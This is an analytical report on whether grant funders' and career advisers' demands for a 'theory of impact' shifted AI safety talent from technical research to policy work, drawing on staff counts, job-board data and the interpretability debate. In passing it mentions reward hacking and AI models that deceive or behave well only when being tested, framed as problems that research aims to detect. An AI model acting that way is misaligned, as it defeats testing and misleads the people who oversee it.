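# Did funders' and advisers' demands for impact push AI safety talent toward policy careers?

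## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

AI safety, broadly defined, is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It has two main career paths. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and measuring whether they do. AI governance is work on the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Technical research dominated the field's early years. AI governance had only a handful of researchers in 2017, but according to one count, it had about as many staff as technical AI safety by 2025.

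Several things could have caused that change, including pressure from within the field. Philanthropic funders paid for much of the field's growth, career advisers guided many newcomers, and both asked people to explain how their work would lower the risk from AI. Someone planning to work in Congress could perhaps answer more easily than someone studying the internals of a neural network. If so, asking that question may have shifted money, encouragement and eventually people toward policy.

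### The work and the organisations

Interpretability research is a typical technical job. Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot tell why a model gave a particular answer just by reading those numbers. Interpretability researchers look for the internal computations behind a given behaviour. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes interpretability as auditing opaque mechanisms and traces it to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned philosophers' worries about advanced AI into five research problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

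A policy career is any job in AI governance, whether in government, a think tank, an advocacy group or a company's policy team. One example is a congressional staffer who handles AI for a senator. The staffer briefs the senator, meets companies and outside experts, and drafts text for bills. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice for people who want to do as much good as they can, singled out this kind of job in its 2023 review of governance careers, which also covered policy research, company policy teams, lobbying, auditing and international work. Advocacy is work to persuade lawmakers or the public to adopt a policy, as distinct from research on which policy is best.

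Some jobs involve both technical work and policy, so counting every government employee as a convert to policy would overstate the shift. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the US and UK government institutes hired leading technical researchers, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Such researchers may continue doing technical work in government. Another example is "technical AI governance", the use of technical expertise to shape policy. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gave experts' enthusiasm for this work as its first reason for ranking governance above technical research.

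Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded AI safety since 2015 and is by far the field's largest donor. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it gave the field roughly $400 million in grants in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until 2026, when its managers decided to step back, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF*. 80,000 Hours is the main career adviser of the three. It is not independent of Coefficient Giving, which has supported it, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the funder's staff.

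### What a theory of impact looks like

A theory of impact, which funders also call a theory of change or a path to impact, is a step-by-step account of how a piece of work would reduce risk from AI. In an invented example, the interpretability researcher develops a method that detects, from a model's internal activity, that the model behaves well only when it is being tested. AI companies run the method on each new model before release. It flags a dangerous model that had passed every ordinary check, and the company prevents an accident by retraining the model or keeping it off the market.

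The staffer might become the person his office trusts on AI. When a relevant bill comes up, he might draft a clause that requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous capabilities and report the results to a federal agency. If Congress passes the bill with the clause intact and the agency enforces it, a company that would have skipped the tests might run them, find that its model gives real help with building a biological weapon, and withhold the model until engineers have fixed the problem.

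Both chains end with a dangerous model held back, and any step in either could fail. The researcher's first step is already uncertain, because the method may not exist or may fail on the next generation of models. The staffer's early steps are less doubtful, since legislators often add clauses to bills, and an outsider can check whether those steps happened. His testing requirement is an intermediate goal, which people pursue because they expect it to improve the final outcome.

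That expectation may be wrong. A strict rule in one country could push development to places with lower safety standards, as Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance worried in 2020. Not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm is called sign uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns would-be staffers that the work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most governance paths, and that they may never learn whether a policy they helped enact was beneficial.

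An impact demand is a funder's or adviser's requirement that a person give a convincing theory of impact before getting money or a recommendation. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants used the same wording in their application forms, including the question "what is the path to impact?", according to *Grant applications and grand narratives*, a post by an applicant named Elizabeth. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers also make grants, is less strict. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, the fund is most excited about people with a clear theory of change, but a sufficiently good project can win money with a vaguer case. Such a preference would influence fewer people than a strict requirement.

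### The claim in four steps

Put as a chain, the claim is this:

1. Policy work grew relative to technical work.
2. The theory of impact for policy work was easier to state.
3. Funders and advisers rewarded policy work for that reason.
4. People changed careers in response.

The first step is about policy work's share of the field, so growth in policy work alone cannot establish it. If technical work grew as fast, there is no shift to explain. Such counts usually use full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job.

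The second step is about how easily a person can tell a story of impact, whether or not it is true. Policy applicants have some good examples to draw on. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to remove weapons and secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, and says that examples like it inspire the funder's own grants. Impact is harder to prove. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* points out that evaluators can rarely run randomised trials on policy work, that several groups usually push on the same issue, and that it is unclear what makes a good AI regulation. But an applicant can give a clear account of work that nobody can measure, so these difficulties count against the second step only to the extent that funders pressed for evidence behind the account.

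The claim depends mostly on the words "for that reason" in the third step. A funder may back a policy project because its theory of impact is clear or because Congress has just taken up a bill, and the grant record would look the same in either case. It is also unclear how hard the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, pressed its grantees. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it began by giving grantees substantial flexibility and funded people who disagreed with one another about the risks. According to the *Bulletin*, it usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications. In those cases, its staff may supply the theory of impact themselves, which makes the grantee's skill at stating one less important.

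The fourth step requires that rewards change what people do. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that past training and career programmes had large and predictable effects on people who now work on AI safety. Its author works on the team that pays for such programmes, so its argument calls for some caution. An effect on how many people entered the field also does not show which branch they chose.

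The claim needs all four steps, so it can be no more probable than the least likely one, and it is usually much less probable. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time. The conclusion also depends on which step fails. If the impact of technical work was easier to explain, the same demands would have pushed people away from policy. If funders favoured policy for some other reason, people were responding to that preference rather than to demands for impact. If people had already decided to move into policy, funders paid for moves that would have happened anyway.

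### Has anyone argued it?

Nobody appears to have made the whole argument in print, so it is best treated as a hypothesis, though parts of it have support. Elizabeth writes that the impact question gave her an urge to exaggerate. While applying for money to review the literature on stimulants, she found herself adding a testing protocol she had no wish to develop, which she cut before submitting. The demand for impact influenced her plans, which is roughly what the third and fourth steps require, but this is one application and has nothing to do with policy. A comment on the same post points against the hypothesis, because it lists technical AI safety research, but not AI policy, among the projects that easily supply a convincing grand narrative. Elizabeth replied that "do technical alignment research" is not a plan without specifics.

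Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat career advice as one of four practices that hold the AI safety community together, and they stress how much donors' money strengthened the community. They do not argue that either the advice or the money favoured policy careers.

Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* is the account closest in subject to the claim, but it explains the shift differently. They describe a movement that had concentrated on technical research and then turned much of its attention to policy, while Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its policy grants. They date the change to the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and tie it to the surge of public and political attention that followed. They also describe a culture preoccupied with counterfactual impact, the difference between what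 happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. They say this preoccupation makes grantmakers uncertain and quarrelsome, but never that it tilted them toward policy.

### The rival explanations

Campos and Schiff's history suggests government demand as a rival explanation: officials began to want help with AI, and jobs and grants followed. Their chapter also has evidence that could support a second explanation, funders' staffing limits. They report that grantmakers with advanced machine-learning skills are hard to hire and keep. A funder without such staff might approve few technical grants, however well applicants stated their case.

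A third rival explanation is that people doubted technical work would finish in time. Campos and Schiff describe a camp that considers the technical problem so hard that governments should enforce a pause in advanced AI development until a solution is in sight. Someone who holds that view would put policy first whatever funders asked for. The last explanation is that people chose policy on their own judgement. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), some people in the field said its past neglect of policy was a mistake. But the interviewees reached no consensus on the field's mistakes, and the research they found most exciting included interpretability as well as governance.

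| Explanation | Timing | Grant decisions | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact demands (the claim) | Policy's share rises once funders and advisers ask for theories of impact, even before 2023 | Policy applicants beat technical applicants of similar ability, and a clear theory of impact settles close cases | Funders cite the clarity of the case; people say they could not justify technical work |
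| Government demand | Little change before ChatGPT, then a jump in 2023 | Grants follow bills, new agencies and vacant government posts | New openings in government |
| Funders' staffing limits | Technical grants stall when technical grantmakers are scarce and recover after hiring | Strong technical proposals wait or fail whatever their theory of impact | A shortage of people to evaluate proposals |
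| Doubts that technical work would finish in time | Policy's share rises as people come to expect advanced AI sooner | Money goes to work that could slow or restrain AI; long technical projects lose most | Too little time |
| People's own judgement | Moves spread over years, unconnected to funders' rules | People move first, or without a grant | Past neglect of policy, or personal fit |

Several of these could be true together, and government demand is the hardest to separate from the claim. Once a bill is before Congress, a staffer's theory of impact gets shorter and more believable, so a funder who rewards clear theories will reward him more, even though the change was in Washington. The years before 2023 help separate the two because governments were paying little attention. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an earlier career profile from 80,000 Hours, describes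 a time when almost anyone who entered policy research quickly became one of the top 30 or so people in the field. If policy's share was already climbing in those years, that would support the claim. If it stayed flat under the same demands from funders and advisers and then jumped in 2023, that would point to government demand.

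## Did policy work grow faster than technical work?

The best-known counts of the field's staff suggest that policy work grew faster than technical work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical AI safety, up from his 2022 estimates of about 300 and 100. On those figures, technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew fivefold, and the non-technical share of the field rose from 25 percent to about 45 percent.

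The true shift was probably smaller, because he seems to have counted policy staff more generously the second time. Some ways of calculating the 2022 numbers from his data show no shift.

### How McAleese counted

For each organisation he could find, McAleese recorded the founding year and estimated how many FTEs worked on AI safety. He based each estimate on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the results intuitive guesses. His non-technical table has 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. His technical table has 629 FTEs, of whom 604 are at organisations that still exist.

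"Non-technical" is a broader category than policy careers. Of the 489 FTEs, 223 are at organisations that McAleese labels as governance, 161 at research organisations and 79 at advocacy groups. Most of the rest are at Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress. The research group includes 15 people at Open Philanthropy, so the growth attributed to the main funder's grants includes some of its staff.

McAleese also estimated growth from 2010 to 2025, at 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for non-technical staff. The non-technical rate is hard to reconcile with his own totals, in which non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500 in three years, or about 71 percent a year. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600 over the same three years, or 26 percent a year.

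The mismatch arises because McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 size from the year it was founded. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI, founded in 2018, has 40 FTEs in his table, so his model also gives it 40 FTEs in 2018. The organisations founded by 2017 add up to 224 FTEs for that year, but 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017. When a reader who remembered 2015 told McAleese that his figure for that year was too high, he agreed and blamed this assumption.

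The 30 percent rate is especially sensitive to the 2010 starting number. The non-technical data for that year consists only of the 10 FTEs that the model assigns to DeepMind, the AI company founded that year. Growth from 10 to 489 FTEs in 15 years works out to 30 percent a year, which is probably where the figure comes from. If DeepMind had employed 2 non-technical FTEs in 2010 instead of 10, the same calculation would give 44 percent. The fitted rates are therefore weak evidence of what happened after 2022.

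### Did the two counts cover the same people?

The totals for 2022 and 2025 are better evidence, since he made the first count at the time. But they measure growth only if both cover the same kinds of people. Of the 45 non-technical organisations in the 2025 table, 25 already existed in 2022, and those 25 account for 294 FTEs. If the 2022 total of 100 was right and covered all 25, they nearly tripled in size in three years.

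Some of these organisations surely grew, but in at least one case most of the apparent growth came from looser counting. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute in Cambridge, had 4 people in the revised 2022 count and 25 in the 2025 count. A researcher at the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks in question, which would mean about 6 people, and growth of about 2 rather than 21. McAleese said he could lower the estimate.

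Readers thought the 2022 count was already too high. One argued that the non-technical total should be about 55 rather than the 93 then listed. The reader said that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, did not focus on AI safety, and that two other organisations on the list employed no full-time non-technical researchers. McAleese removed those two and cut Epoch AI from 10 people to 4. He kept the think tank at 10 because it seemed to have a core group of about five researchers, 20 to 30 others and a high output, though he acknowledged that only about half of its publications that year were about AI governance.

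If the correct count was 55, non-technical staff grew even faster, by about 109 percent a year. But counting that strictly would also lower the 2025 total, which includes 20 FTEs at the think tank, twice as many as in the figure the reader had disputed.

McAleese also searched more widely in 2025, partly by using Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool that did not exist in 2022. One reader noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upward, apparently because he was finding people who had already been in the field, and suggested that he might still be missing a third to a half of the technical researchers. If the wider search found more overlooked policy groups than technical ones, the result would look like growth in policy.

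The technical counts also contain errors, most of which make policy's share in 2025 look too large. The 2022 total of 300 included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and academics. The 2025 table has no general entry for such people, though it names a few of them. Readers also said that the counts for some teams were too low. McAleese gives Google DeepMind 30 technical FTEs, while one reader put its safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he counts teams working full time on safety and may miss people at the large companies who work on it only some of the time.

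The table below compares four estimates of 2022 staff. The last two start from the 2025 lists, which avoids the change in definition but requires a guess about how each organisation grew. One assumes, as McAleese does, that organisations were always their present size. The other assumes that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, which he calls perhaps more realistic.

| Basis for the 2022 figures | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Non-technical share |
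|---|---|---|---|
| His 2022 count | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| His 2022 count, with the reader's non-technical figure | 300 | 55 | 15% |
| 2025 lists, every organisation already at its 2025 size | 386 | 294 | 43% |
| 2025 lists, every organisation growing steadily from one person | about 160 | about 160 | 50% |

The non-technical share was 45 percent in 2025, so whether it rose or fell depends on which row is most accurate. In the third row the share barely changes, and in the fourth it falls. One reader of the 2025 post wrote that, based on the graphs, governance seemed to be growing more slowly than technical safety even in the last three years.

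The third and fourth rows are not very believable. The third would be right only if no organisation grew between 2022 and 2025. The fourth gives about half as many technical staff as he counted in 2022. His 2022 count is the best starting point because he made it from the organisations as they were that year.

A cautious estimate can start from that count and ignore any growth at older organisations, where the change in definition distorts the comparison most. Organisations founded since 2023 have 195 non-technical FTEs, bringing the non-technical total to 295. They also have 243 technical FTEs, and three technical groups with 25 FTEs have closed, so the technical total is 518. The non-technical share then rises from 25 to 36 percent, a little over half the rise in the headline figures. Policy's share probably did grow after 2022, as the first step of the claim requires, but by how much is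 very uncertain.

### How much of the growth was in government?

The largest entry in the non-technical table is the European AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI regulation, with 50 FTEs. The UK AI Security Institute has 25 and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has 10. These three government bodies have 85 FTEs, or 44 percent of the 195 at organisations founded since 2023. They account for 22 percent of the increase from 100 to 489 FTEs, but that increase includes any growth due to looser counting.

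Governments hired for technical work too. The UK institute has another 50 FTEs in the technical table, about a fifth of the 243 at new technical organisations. Excluding the three government bodies lowers the cautious estimate of the non-technical share in 2025 from 36 to 31 percent, so they account for about half of the rise in that estimate. Their sizes are guesses, as are those of the other organisations.

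Philanthropic funders' demands for a theory of impact cannot explain why those jobs exist, because governments created them and pay the salaries. Career advisers may still have influenced who applied. Funders' demands could more easily explain the other 110 new non-technical FTEs, since many of them are at the kind of nonprofit that depends on donations. They include 20 FTEs at PauseAI and 10 at ControlAI, both advocacy groups.

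One organisation in McAleese's data, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved from technical work to advocacy. One of the oldest technical groups, it appears in the technical table with 10 FTEs and a closing date of 2024, and in the non-technical table as an advocacy group founded in 2024 with 5 FTEs.

The founding dates also give evidence about the years before 2023, when governments were paying less attention, and they require less guesswork than the staff numbers. The next table sorts the organisations that still exist by founding date.

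| Founded | Non-technical organisations | Their FTEs in 2025 | Technical organisations | Their FTEs in 2025 | Non-technical share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | 10 | 114 | 9 | 90 | 56% |
| 2018–2020 | 9 | 113 | 5 | 44 | 72% |
| 2021–2022 | 6 | 67 | 22 | 227 | 23% |
| 2023–2025 | 20 | 195 | 30 | 243 | 45% |

Policy's share of new organisations dropped sharply in 2021 and 2022, when the AI company Anthropic and many smaller technical groups started up, then roughly doubled from 2023. That timing is closer to what we would expect from government demand. If demands for impact from funders and advisers had been steadily pushing the field toward policy, the share should have been rising before 2023.

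But this is weak evidence. The table doesn't show hiring at older organisations, and some of the older policy groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, work on many issues besides catastrophic risk. Anthropic is a private company, so its founding shows little about what grantmakers were rewarding.

### Vacancies and applicants

Job advertisements are a partial check because they don't rely on guesses about staff numbers. 80,000 Hours runs a job board for work that could reduce the largest risks from AI. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports an average of 63 AI roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67 percent. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high through 2024. Nonprofits usually posted the most jobs, but government and company jobs each briefly overtook them in early 2024.

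That timing again fits government demand, but the board's listings also depend on its staff, who choose which jobs to list and which skills to tag, and who have become better at finding jobs over the years. 80,000 Hours also notes that policy listings rose around the time it put AI governance at the top of its career rankings. If its staff looked harder for policy jobs after that decision, part of the rise would reflect the adviser's preference rather than employers' demand.

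Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers the same board from March 2023 to March 2026. Research was a main skill in 43 percent of the postings, policy in 24 percent and software engineering in 21 percent. Of the 890 policy postings, 414 were also tagged as research, so the figures do not fully separate technical work from policy work. Zurek's totals cover the whole three years, so they cannot show whether policy's share was rising.

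Much of the demand for policy skills in these postings came from the state. Public institutions posted 11 percent of all the jobs but 24 percent of the policy jobs. More than half of their 386 postings came from the UK AI Security Institute, which sought researchers more often than it sought policy specialists. Employers that Zurek identified as nonprofits posted 131 policy jobs, compared with 212 at public institutions. The nonprofit figure is probably too low because Zurek did not classify many small employers.

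Google Scholar profiles, which researchers label by subject themselves, also suggest growth. McAleese found 45 people with the "AI governance" label in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, a faster increase than even in his count of non-technical staff. But the label is easy to add, and it became more attractive as the subject became better known. McAleese gives no matching figure for technical researchers.

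For applicants, the most detailed figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and they could choose more than one track:

| Track | Applicants | Offers |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 36 |
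| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 |

About one in five MATS applicants chose policy and strategy, while three in four chose empirical research, which is mostly experiments on AI systems. Four percent of policy applicants got an offer, compared with 6 percent of empirical research applicants. The applicant shares suggest that technical work had not lost its appeal, but MATS is an unusual place to look for policy applicants, since people who want to work in Congress have other programmes to choose from. None of those programmes seems to have published comparable figures over time.

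MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports completed applications across all tracks: 1,184 for the sixth cohort, 878, 1,454 and 1,296 for the next three, and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. MATS does not split the earlier cohorts by track, so policy's share of applicants may have risen or fallen. There also seems to be no staff count for 2026. But the programme was growing and most applicants still applied for empirical research, so any shift toward policy by 2026 had not left technical work short of people who wanted to do it.

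## Was the case for policy work easier to state?

In 2020 the field's largest funder did not know which AI policies to support. Luke Muehlhauser, who led governance grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was hard to find intermediate goals that would clearly improve the outcome of "transformative AI", his term for software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He could not say whether speeding up AI would help or harm. Faster progress might bring economic growth that made politics more cooperative, or it might leave too little time to develop safeguards. His team had no concrete list of goals because it kept changing its mind about what effects those goals would have.

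This is the best evidence against the claim's second step, that policy work's theory of impact was easier to state. Muehlhauser had money to give to people pursuing a good goal, so he had a strong reason to name one if he could. This became easier in 2023, when people in the field began to propose specific laws and rules. Technical researchers, by contrast, could list many ways their work might reduce risk, but they disagreed about whether any of them would succeed.

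### What possible harm does to a grant's value

Muehlhauser explained the cost of sign uncertainty with an example. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of creating 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000.

Now suppose the grant could also backfire. It still has a 40 percent chance of creating 100 units of benefit, but it now has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40 percent chance of achieving nothing. The expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but it is worth half as much. Since Muehlhauser's team looked for a minimum expected benefit per dollar, a drop like this could rule a grant out. He wrote that uncertainty about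 whether a goal would do good or harm often lowered its value enough for the team not to prioritise it.

Extending the example slightly shows why he also wanted to fund research on the goals themselves. If research could reveal in advance that a grant would do harm, the funder would decline it in those 20 percent of cases. It would then spend $800,000 on average and still expect 40 units, at $20,000 each plus the cost of the research. Research into which goals would help was one of the team's priorities.

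An applicant could describe both of Muehlhauser's grants in the same words, because each has a 40 percent chance of the same success. They differ only in a bad outcome that the applicant has little reason to mention. A funder who rewarded clear success stories would rate the two equally, but Muehlhauser valued the second half as much as the first. He also wrote that he encountered sign uncertainty more often in governance grants than in grants for technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers want. At this funder in 2020, then, hard questions about impact should have hurt policy proposals more than technical ones.

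### Policy work before 2023

The difficulty dates from the field's early days. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) wrote that tangled and poorly defined research questions were holding AI policy back. He called for "disentanglement research" to work out the field's basic concepts and questions, and expected much of the concrete policy work to wait for it. Flynn has since withdrawn his endorsement of the post, so it is better evidence of how the field looked in 2017 than of his later views.

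Four years later, Muehlhauser (2021) wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that his programme, the main funder, had struggled since about 2015 to find enough grants that met its standard, so it could not spend as quickly as it wanted. He blamed three bottlenecks.

The first was a shortage of people. Muehlhauser wanted to fund longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, but he guessed there were only a few thousand in the world. Few of them had the skills for AI governance, so the vast majority of his governance grants supported people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists.

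The second was the lack of clear goals. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, and he found very little consensus about which would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion. The problem seemed less severe to him in pandemic prevention, which his employer also funded.

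The third bottleneck made the second harder to fix. There were few longtermists to do the research needed to show which goals were worth pursuing, and it was difficult to define projects that other researchers could usefully do without sharing the longtermist perspective.

The second and third bottlenecks count directly against the claim. The first suggests a different reason for funders to encourage policy careers, namely that they needed more people, regardless of how well those people could explain their impact.

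Muehlhauser's standard was unusually demanding, though, because he wanted to know how a policy would affect the outcome of a technology that might be decades away. An applicant could offer a less ambitious account of how their work would help. Allan Dafoe, a founder of the field, supplied one for researchers in *AI Governance* (2020). He argued that governance research should produce assets, such as strategic insights or a shared understanding of the risks, that will help whoever later makes the important decisions, whether they are heads of state, generals, company executives or AI researchers. A policy researcher could give this account without knowing which decision would matter or which option would be best.

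The same approach works for a career. Someone could propose to learn how government works, become a trusted adviser and be ready when AI became urgent. 80,000 Hours' *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* recommended an early plan close to this, telling newcomers to spend their first few years learning rather than pushing a specific proposal. Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund this kind of preparation, including scholarships and training for government staff. So a policy career was easier to justify than a specific policy proposal. But technical researchers could argue just as generally that people who understand today's AI systems will be better placed to make later ones safe.

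By late 2022, there were plenty of candidate goals for AI governance, and the difficulty was choosing among them. That October and November, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a survey to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, what their "theory of victory" was (their main plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI well), and how high they estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe to be.

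Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey seven years after its first governance grants, which suggests it was still trying to learn which goals to fund. Rethink Priorities shares the results only with people who request access, so there is no public record of how far the respondents agreed. One reader exploring the field found the list valuable because it showed how much there was to do, and contrasted this with the view that progress in technical alignment does not scale. For that reader, at least, a long list made policy look more open to newcomers, even without agreement on which items were good.

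### Theories of impact for interpretability

Technical researchers had many theories of impact. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda (2022), who then worked at Anthropic, collected 19 that he had heard. He later said the list took him one to three hours to write. The theories include checking a finished model for deception before release and using evidence of deception to persuade the whole field to slow down. One entry was that the research might not need a theory of impact, since it was hard to imagine a world where understanding AI systems would not help.

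Some of the theories depended on policy, such as the idea that tools for auditing AI systems would help regulators write more effective rules. When Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate all 19, its favourite was that interpretability would speed up other alignment research. The two theories rated lowest were about enabling regulation and helping rival developers trust one another. Nanda described the ratings as very off-the-cuff, but they suggest that in early 2022 technical researchers did not see policy as the obvious way for their work to matter.

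Not everyone found these theories easy to explain. A forum editor who featured Nanda's *Longlist* admitted to having long assumed that interpretability must help somehow, but finding it surprisingly hard to say how. In the same discussion, the researcher Rohin Shah questioned the theory that auditing a finished model would prevent a disaster. He argued that if the audit shows the model is safe, it would have been safe without the audit. If the audit shows the model is deadly, its developer doesn't release it, but someone else builds another that causes the disaster anyway.

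Shah accepted that an audit could give people more time to work on safety if its results convinced other developers of the danger. This would help only if people had been unsure about the risk, the evidence persuaded them, and the extra time was enough to matter. He was more optimistic about using interpretability during training to remove deception. A year later he wrote that he had understated the value of auditing, because developers who know that a rival audits its models thoroughly may feel less need to race. Both ways auditing could help depend on how other developers react, which is a problem for governance as much as for interpretability.

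Charbel-Raphaël (2023) made the most thorough attack in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He recalled that when he presented interpretability after a talk on AI risks, someone in the audience asked what the point of it was. He argued that simpler methods would probably do any given job better, that researchers were far from being able to detect deception from a model's internals, and that nobody knew clearly what success would look like. He also thought the research could help companies build more powerful AI, so technical work, too, might do more harm than good.

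Richard Ngo, another researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that people could not have described the uses of electricity before they knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later defence of the research, accepted that the attack gave three valid general reasons for doubt.

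In a review of his own post more than a year later, Charbel-Raphaël withdrew much of the argument about harm. He still could not name a technique for studying a model's internal mechanisms that beat older methods on a practical task outside simplified models. By then he had co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, and he was very confident that this work reduced risk much more than his earlier work had. His case fits part of the claim, since he doubted the impact of technical research and changed direction. But he gives his own judgement as the reason, not a funder's demand.

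The case for interpretability is also harder to state than the case for some other technical work. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon has a shorter theory of impact, because a developer or government can act on the result directly. Charbel-Raphaël himself recommended benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and demonstrations of deceptive AI. Comparing policy work only with interpretability would therefore make technical work look harder to justify than it was.

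From 2017 to 2022, the case for technical work was probably easier to state than the case for policy work. A technical researcher could list several ways the work might help, even if experts doubted them, and usually had less need to argue that success would be good. Policy specialists often could not agree on whether success in their own work would be good. But the evidence comes mostly from funders and established researchers, and newcomers may have found the general case for a policy career simple enough.

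### Concrete proposals from 2023

By April 2023, Muehlhauser could name policy goals. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), he recalled his earlier difficulty in doing so, wrote that much had changed, and listed policies he thought would reduce the risk. The government would track advanced chips and require licences to bring large numbers of them together and to build the most powerful models. Developers would have to test those models, have independent auditors run some of the tests, guard the models against theft, and report certain accidents.

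An applicant could build a theory of impact on any of these. The argument for chip tracking is that a government cannot enforce limits on dangerous training runs if developers can use chips it does not know about. Someone with the right expertise could propose to design the tracking system, draft the law or persuade Congress to pass it.

The number of proposals grew quickly. By July 2023, someone had compiled a list of collections of them, *List of lists of government AI policy ideas* (2023). Politicians also produced their own. Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* mentions Senator Josh Hawley's principles for AI regulation in June 2023, President Biden's executive order that October, and a framework for reducing extreme AI risks from Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues in April 2024.

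Muehlhauser warned that nobody had examined any of his 12 ideas closely enough, that they could do more harm than good, and that none was detailed enough to implement immediately. He also left out most of his reasoning and said the post should not convince anyone. In the comments on a forum copy of the list, one reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would share that reasoning. Another, who had just complained about the lack of concrete proposals, wanted a detailed post on each idea.

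The economist Tyler Cowen disputed several of the proposals. He thought that requiring security features on chips, which could let the government monitor how people used them, might create a complete surveillance society for computers. He opposed making developers liable for harms caused by such a general technology, and he complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the proposals. Critics could now object to specific ideas, which had been hard to do when the field had no agreed goals.

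A looser standard on Muehlhauser's part may also explain some of the change since 2020. In the earlier post he was looking for goals that would clearly help, while in 2023 he offered tentative personal guesses about what would help on average. He explained that many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. Public interest seems to have given him new cases to state and made him more willing to state uncertain ones.

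Technical researchers benefited from the same proposals. Muehlhauser's ideas included government funding for particular kinds of alignment, interpretability and testing research, and mandatory tests of the most powerful models. Someone would have to invent those tests, and a researcher working on them could now point to a proposed rule that might make companies use the results.

Researchers also got more practice at stating theories of impact. In the summer of 2023, a workshop for AI researchers included a session on how studying a model's internals might reduce risk, which its organiser described in *Impact stories for model internals*. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* later gave a one-sentence theory of change for one approach to interpretability, in which researchers would apply their skills to concrete problems and quickly develop tools for monitoring and controlling AI.

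From 2023 to 2025, the case for policy work was probably slightly easier to state than the case for interpretability. It was little or no easier to state than the case for research on testing, since both could cite the same proposed rules. Demands for a theory of impact could have favoured policy from 2023, when policy's share of new organisations rose, but before then they would more likely have favoured technical work.

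After 2025, advocates still had to deal with uncertainty about whether a policy would do good or harm. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for avoiding overregulation in the short term and looking for policies that reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Such policies are easier to defend to people who disagree about whether slower progress would be good.

### Stating a case and checking it

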